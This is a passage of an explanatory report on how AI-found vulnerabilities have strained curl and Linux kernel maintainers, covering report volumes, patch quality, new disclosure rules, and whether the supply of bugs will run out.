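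Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* lists six security team members, who also lead the project's development and are not paid for the role. By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). He was working more than ever before, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

The team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to reviewing features and improving documentation, work that security reports had pushed aside. No emergency came up, and no customer bought a support contract out of worry. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, and he expected that some finders had saved their reports for August.

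The project's release statistics are consistent with such a delay:

| curl release | Days since the previous one | Bug fixes | Bug fixes per day | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0, 29 April 2026 | 49 | 282 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 56 | 265 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 70 | 302 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 42 | 281 | 6.7 | 24 |

(The figures for 8.21.0 come from the differences between the running totals of the other releases.) The release that followed the pause had few security fixes, and the next one had by far the most. In April Stenberg had predicted close to 50 vulnerabilities for the whole year, but by mid-November the team had confirmed 81.

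### What the suggested patches were worth

In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects with Anthropic's models. On 5 November Anthropic sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. Each came with an input that reproduced the problem, and many came with a suggested patch. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports, of 45 |
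|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing. Some of the patches were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg doesn't say how many patches were in each group, so we can't calculate a success rate. However, this evidence comes from the people who had to decide what to merge.

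The one completely wrong report included a patch that would have replaced correct code in curl with a worse version, introducing the vulnerability the report described.

When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the 41 bugs were still open, so the team had dealt with about 30 within weeks. That is far above the 5% for Anthropic's direct reports overall. Curl had asked for the scan and its maintainers know the code well, which suggests that the fix rate depends at least as much on the recipient as on the report. Stenberg still considered leaving the programme because the findings were so trivial. Many involved combinations of options that no real user had ever tried.

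The team had less to do after a similar exercise in June. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A few days later, the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Outsiders can also make patches easier to accept. Over about a year, engineers from the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else has. They also wrote several dozen of the project's commits. Stenberg describes this cooperation as entirely positive. The engineers kept working with the same maintainers and presumably learned what they would accept, which isn't possible when the only contact is an automated email with 45 findings.

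### Linux: many AI fixes, but no count of AI-written ones

Linux kernel maintainers, who far outnumber curl's, had similar problems. In April 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, suspected that AI tools were behind the many small fixes in the new version, and wrote in *Linux 7.0* (Torvalds, 2026) that this might be the "new normal" for a while. In May he estimated that the last two releases had contained about 20% more commits than earlier ones. He called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*.

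That month he also criticised people who used AI to find bugs and then reported them without a fix, which left the work to a few maintainers. A week later he complained about AI-generated fixes. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel* reports that many of them didn't repair anything that had broken recently and could have waited for the next version. Late in a release cycle, even a correct patch takes up reviewers' time and may break something just before users receive the new version.

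Patches also kept arriving when maintainers were away. In July Jakub Kicinski, the networking maintainer, sent Torvalds twice as many fixes as usual, "even for the 'new normal'". In his message, reproduced in *Merge tag 'net-7.2-rc5'* (Torvalds, 2026), he attributed this mainly to his own time off and a conference that had distracted most of the maintainers, "less so the AI generators".

Some reviewers have cut back on reviewing. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, announced in November that because of the number of AI-generated patches, he would generally review only those in the areas he maintains. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used to see AI work once a week, but that it had grown to about half of what he saw in review. That growth is one developer's impression, but the kernel lost some of his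 reviewing time while the number of patches was rising.

It is hard to tell how many of these fixes an AI wrote. In August Torvalds attributed many of the late fixes in Linux 7.2 to reviews by AI tools. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) points out that he wasn't saying AI wrote kernel code. By "various AI fixes" in November, he could have meant patches that AI wrote or patches that people wrote for bugs AI had found.

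The Linux kernel project now asks contributors to tag machine-assisted patches. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted in September that the tags could settle whether AI had made the release so big, but nobody had published a count. A count would understate AI's share if some contributors omitted the tags. Researchers could also use the tags to find AI-assisted fixes and check how often later commits reverted or corrected them, much as Li and Paxson did for human fixes.

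Lbath and colleagues found few reports of how many of an agent's patches hold up. The share of tagged kernel fixes that are later reverted would be better evidence about C code than OpenAI's rollback rate, and anyone could check it.

### New rules for reports

Maintainers traditionally keep a vulnerability secret until they have a fix, assuming that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. That used to be reasonable. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Stenberg similarly describes duplicate reports so detailed that people couldn't have written them independently.

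Linux maintainers now ask people to treat bugs found with a language model as public. This makes sense if someone else using the same model is likely to find the bug soon. In that case, keeping the bug secret mainly excludes developers who could help fix it.

Curl adopted a more limited version on 26 October. People who find vulnerabilities of low or medium severity must report them on the project's public issue tracker, and only more serious ones stay private. In a March comment on LWN's *Significant raise of reports* (2026), a reader had proposed much the same, keeping secret only what has to be secret and publishing the rest, even without a fix, so that everyone could help.

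Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor vulnerabilities because he hopes more people will check the fixes before release. He says that as soon as curl publishes a fix, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or for gaps in the fix. Incomplete fixes may therefore be found much sooner than the half a year typical in Li and Paxson's data, but attackers can search for them with the same tools.

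Two bounty programmes at other organisations now require proof that a reported vulnerability is real, though nobody has measured the effect. Lbath and colleagues advise people who use AI to send maintainers only confirmed findings, each with a proposed fix, and advise funders to pay for reviews and patches before paying for more findings. They present this advice as their own deduction, and it hasn't been tested against the records.

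### Will the supply of bugs run out?

Some practitioners expect the flood of reports to end once AI has checked existing code. Mozilla titled a post about Firefox "The zero-days are numbered" (a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists). In the post, which LWN's *Firefox* quotes, Mozilla reported that it had found no kind of vulnerability that people can discover and Claude Mythos Preview can't. If so, developers who fix everything the model finds should leave very little for human attackers.

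The opposing view, as Lbath and colleagues summarise it, is that fixing bugs one at a time doesn't converge. Simple arithmetic shows when that would be true:

monthly change in remaining bugs = new bugs − fixes × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the number of new bugs that an average fix introduces. Take an invented program with 1,000 bugs, to which ordinary development adds 20 a month, and let *q* be 5%. If the team fixes 60 bugs a month, the total falls by 37 a month and reaches zero in a little over two years. If it can fix only 20, the total rises by one a month, however many bugs AI reports. The outcome depends on how fast people can review and merge correct fixes, and on how carefully they write new code.

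*You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* makes the main case against fixing bugs one at a time. Its author, Gaynor, works for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models are finding these bugs. He argues that a large share of vulnerabilities have the same few causes, so a team should change its code to make those mistakes impossible. His example is an old web application in which every database query was open to injection, meaning an attacker could insert commands into it. His team fixed them all together by writing a single safe function, moving every query to it and having the automatic tests reject any other way of querying the database. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and stopped developers from adding more.

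In terms of the formula, such a change removes many bugs at once and reduces the number of new ones. Gaynor suggests that teams too busy for redesigns accept somewhat slower fixes for individual bugs in the meantime. This is easier when the bugs are minor, as most of curl's are, than when attackers are already exploiting them.

Public records show no sign yet that bugs are running out. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 a year earlier, and the monthly number was still rising in October. Bugs at least ten years old and rated high or critical appeared six to eleven times as often per month as in 2025. Among records for which the bug's age is known, the share of old bugs rose by six to nine points. (Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2–3% of records.)

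These numbers can't settle the dispute, though, because both sides would expect many old bugs to surface while AI is searching old code for the first time. They disagree about what happens afterwards, and most projects haven't reached that stage. One earlier study found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, while another found that vulnerabilities declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

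Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes two better tests. If tools are finding nearly everything, newly reported vulnerabilities should soon be ones that developers added recently, and the number of bug fixes should fall. In April neither had happened at curl. His version of the first test reacts slowly because it uses the average age of all curl vulnerabilities ever found, which a few new ones hardly change. The team has since gone from fixing 5.8 bugs a day before the April release to 6.7 before the October one.

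Curl is a good place to check whether bugs are running out, because so many people have searched it with AI. Even after Aisle's long audit, Anthropic's scanner found a high-severity use-after-free in September and five low-severity vulnerabilities in November. The lower severity in November might be an early sign that serious bugs are becoming scarce. It could also be chance, since curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities in the five years before.

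In November Torvalds passed on a hopeful claim about eBPF, the part of Linux that runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads its development, said that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve, but he added "if true" and said that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point. If the claim is right, eBPF's backlog of known bugs is shrinking, but many unknown bugs may remain, and a stronger model could fill the backlog again.

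The kernel as a whole was still getting busier. Developers had just made 19,671 commits for Linux 7.4, the most for any version, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). AI may not be the only reason. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that developers expected 7.4 to get long-term support, which gave them a reason to get their work in. But three weeks after Torvalds's remark about the tide, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) described an avalanche of fixes in the fifth test version, at a stage when there should be fewer.

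The best-tested way to remove memory-safety bugs as a class is to use a language that prevents them. In Android, where Google writes new code in such languages, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues compared 15 defences and rated the evidence as strong only for this one. That evidence concerns new code, however, and they report that language models had translated at most a few thousand lines of C into safe Rust.

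In November somebody published an AI rewrite of curl that turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust at a stated cost of $8,600. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, isn't tempted to adopt it. In the roughly three weeks the rewrite took, the real project fixed more than 200 bugs that the copy still has. He estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities his team confirmed in 2026, or 17%. The share may be higher in programs that handle memory less carefully than curl does.

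Changing the design of the C code can remove some of these bugs without a rewrite. The use-after-free from September occurred because curl kept a pointer to a finished transfer after the program had freed the transfer's memory. For several years, Stenberg's team has been replacing such pointers with identifiers that curl looks up each time it needs a transfer. This is slightly slower, but an identifier left over from a freed transfer causes a failed lookup instead of an access to freed memory. The work wasn't finished in time to prevent this bug.
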